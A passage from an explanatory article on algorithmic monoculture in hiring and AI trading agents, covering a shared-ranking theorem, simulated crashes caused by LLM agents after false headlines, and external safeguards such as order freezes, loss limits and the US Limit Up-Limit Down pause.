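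Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In a standard model of ranking errors, each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Under this model, the average value of a firm's new employee is as follows.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
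|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it and get 61.8, although they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their own evaluators. When the algorithm ranks a poor candidate too highly, the second firm has to choose from the same flawed ranking, whereas an independent evaluator would have given it a separate one.

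Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second.
- The firm that chooses second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The conditions don't always hold. Under one common ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another, total value falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a weak limit on the harm by showing that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no candidate has negative value and rankings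 are more often right than wrong about any pair. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who proved the original theorem.)

The theorem, Nagaraj and Lee, and Kohli can all be right, because the theorem describes slightly worse decisions on ordinary days, Nagaraj and Lee describe a rare fault, and Kohli describes selling under common risk rules. The finding that capable models behave alike is a more serious problem for advocates of diversity, because a market with ten providers may contain far fewer than ten independent opinions. Variety still protects against a fault or hack that affects only one company's model, but it does very little against a false report that misleads every good model.

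### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. One freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price falls unusually far within a minute. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position's value, and prevents it from buying more than its original 300 shares. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

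| Control | After a false headline | In a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The freeze worked in both cases because it reacts to the price, regardless of why the agents sell. In calm markets, it also halted trading unnecessarily, about 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. When the share's true value dropped by 8%, the freeze and limits together still let the price settle within 0.1% of the new value.

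A loss limit has to stop the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena used ordinary stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds.

Checking sources is harder in practice than in the table. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Real hoaxes have come through a hacked news account and an established press-release service, so an agent that only checked the name of the source would probably have believed them.

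American exchanges already pause trading in individual shares under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). According to the LULD Operating Committee, which runs it, most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

This pause did not start in any of Wang and Saxena's 300 headline runs. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. If a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is then $96.80 and the bottom of the band is $91.96, just below the price. If the share dropped to $92 suddenly, the average would still be about $100, and the price would reach the bottom of the band at $95.

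The result in the example is close enough that details of the real rule could change it. Exchanges update the average only when it has moved by at least 1%, which keeps the band higher for longer. But they average over trades rather than over time, so heavy selling pulls the average down faster. For most smaller companies the band is 10%, so even an instant fall of 9.6% would not reach it. The rule also applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so it does not protect customers whose agents trade at night.

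### Why owners may all choose the same model

An owner who switches to a less accurate model bears the whole loss, while any reduction in the risk of a crash benefits everyone in the market. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem. The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model face a version of it, since neither gains by giving up the shared algorithm alone. Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem in cybersecurity, where firms spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

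Competition can also reward being different. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) studies markets in which producers earn less when others make the same thing. These markets resemble the word game Scattergories, in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Stronger competition leads players to vary their answers more, though still less than would be best for the group. A weaker AI model can also attract users because its answers are unusual.

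Trading sometimes works this way, because once a thousand agents have bought a share on good news, the price has risen and the next buyer gains little. But Raghavan deliberately leaves out markets where matching others is profitable, and a rising bubble is one of them. In the forecasting experiments with bubbles, a more careful model earned little until it began to follow the trend. Agents therefore have the least incentive to differ during a bubble, when variety would help the market most.

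Kohli's remedies avoid part of this problem because they let every owner keep the best model. They had no measurable cost to clients, and spreading orders over five days left clients slightly better off, because smaller orders move the price less. However, Kohli changed all the agents at once. In a real crash, an owner whose agent sold immediately while the others waited would get a better price, so each owner has a reason to want their own agent exempted.

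Broker-level rules would remove that temptation. Wang and Saxena point out that American brokers must already block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that European rules require firms using trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. A broker could apply the same freeze or loss limit to every agent account without knowing which model each agent runs on.
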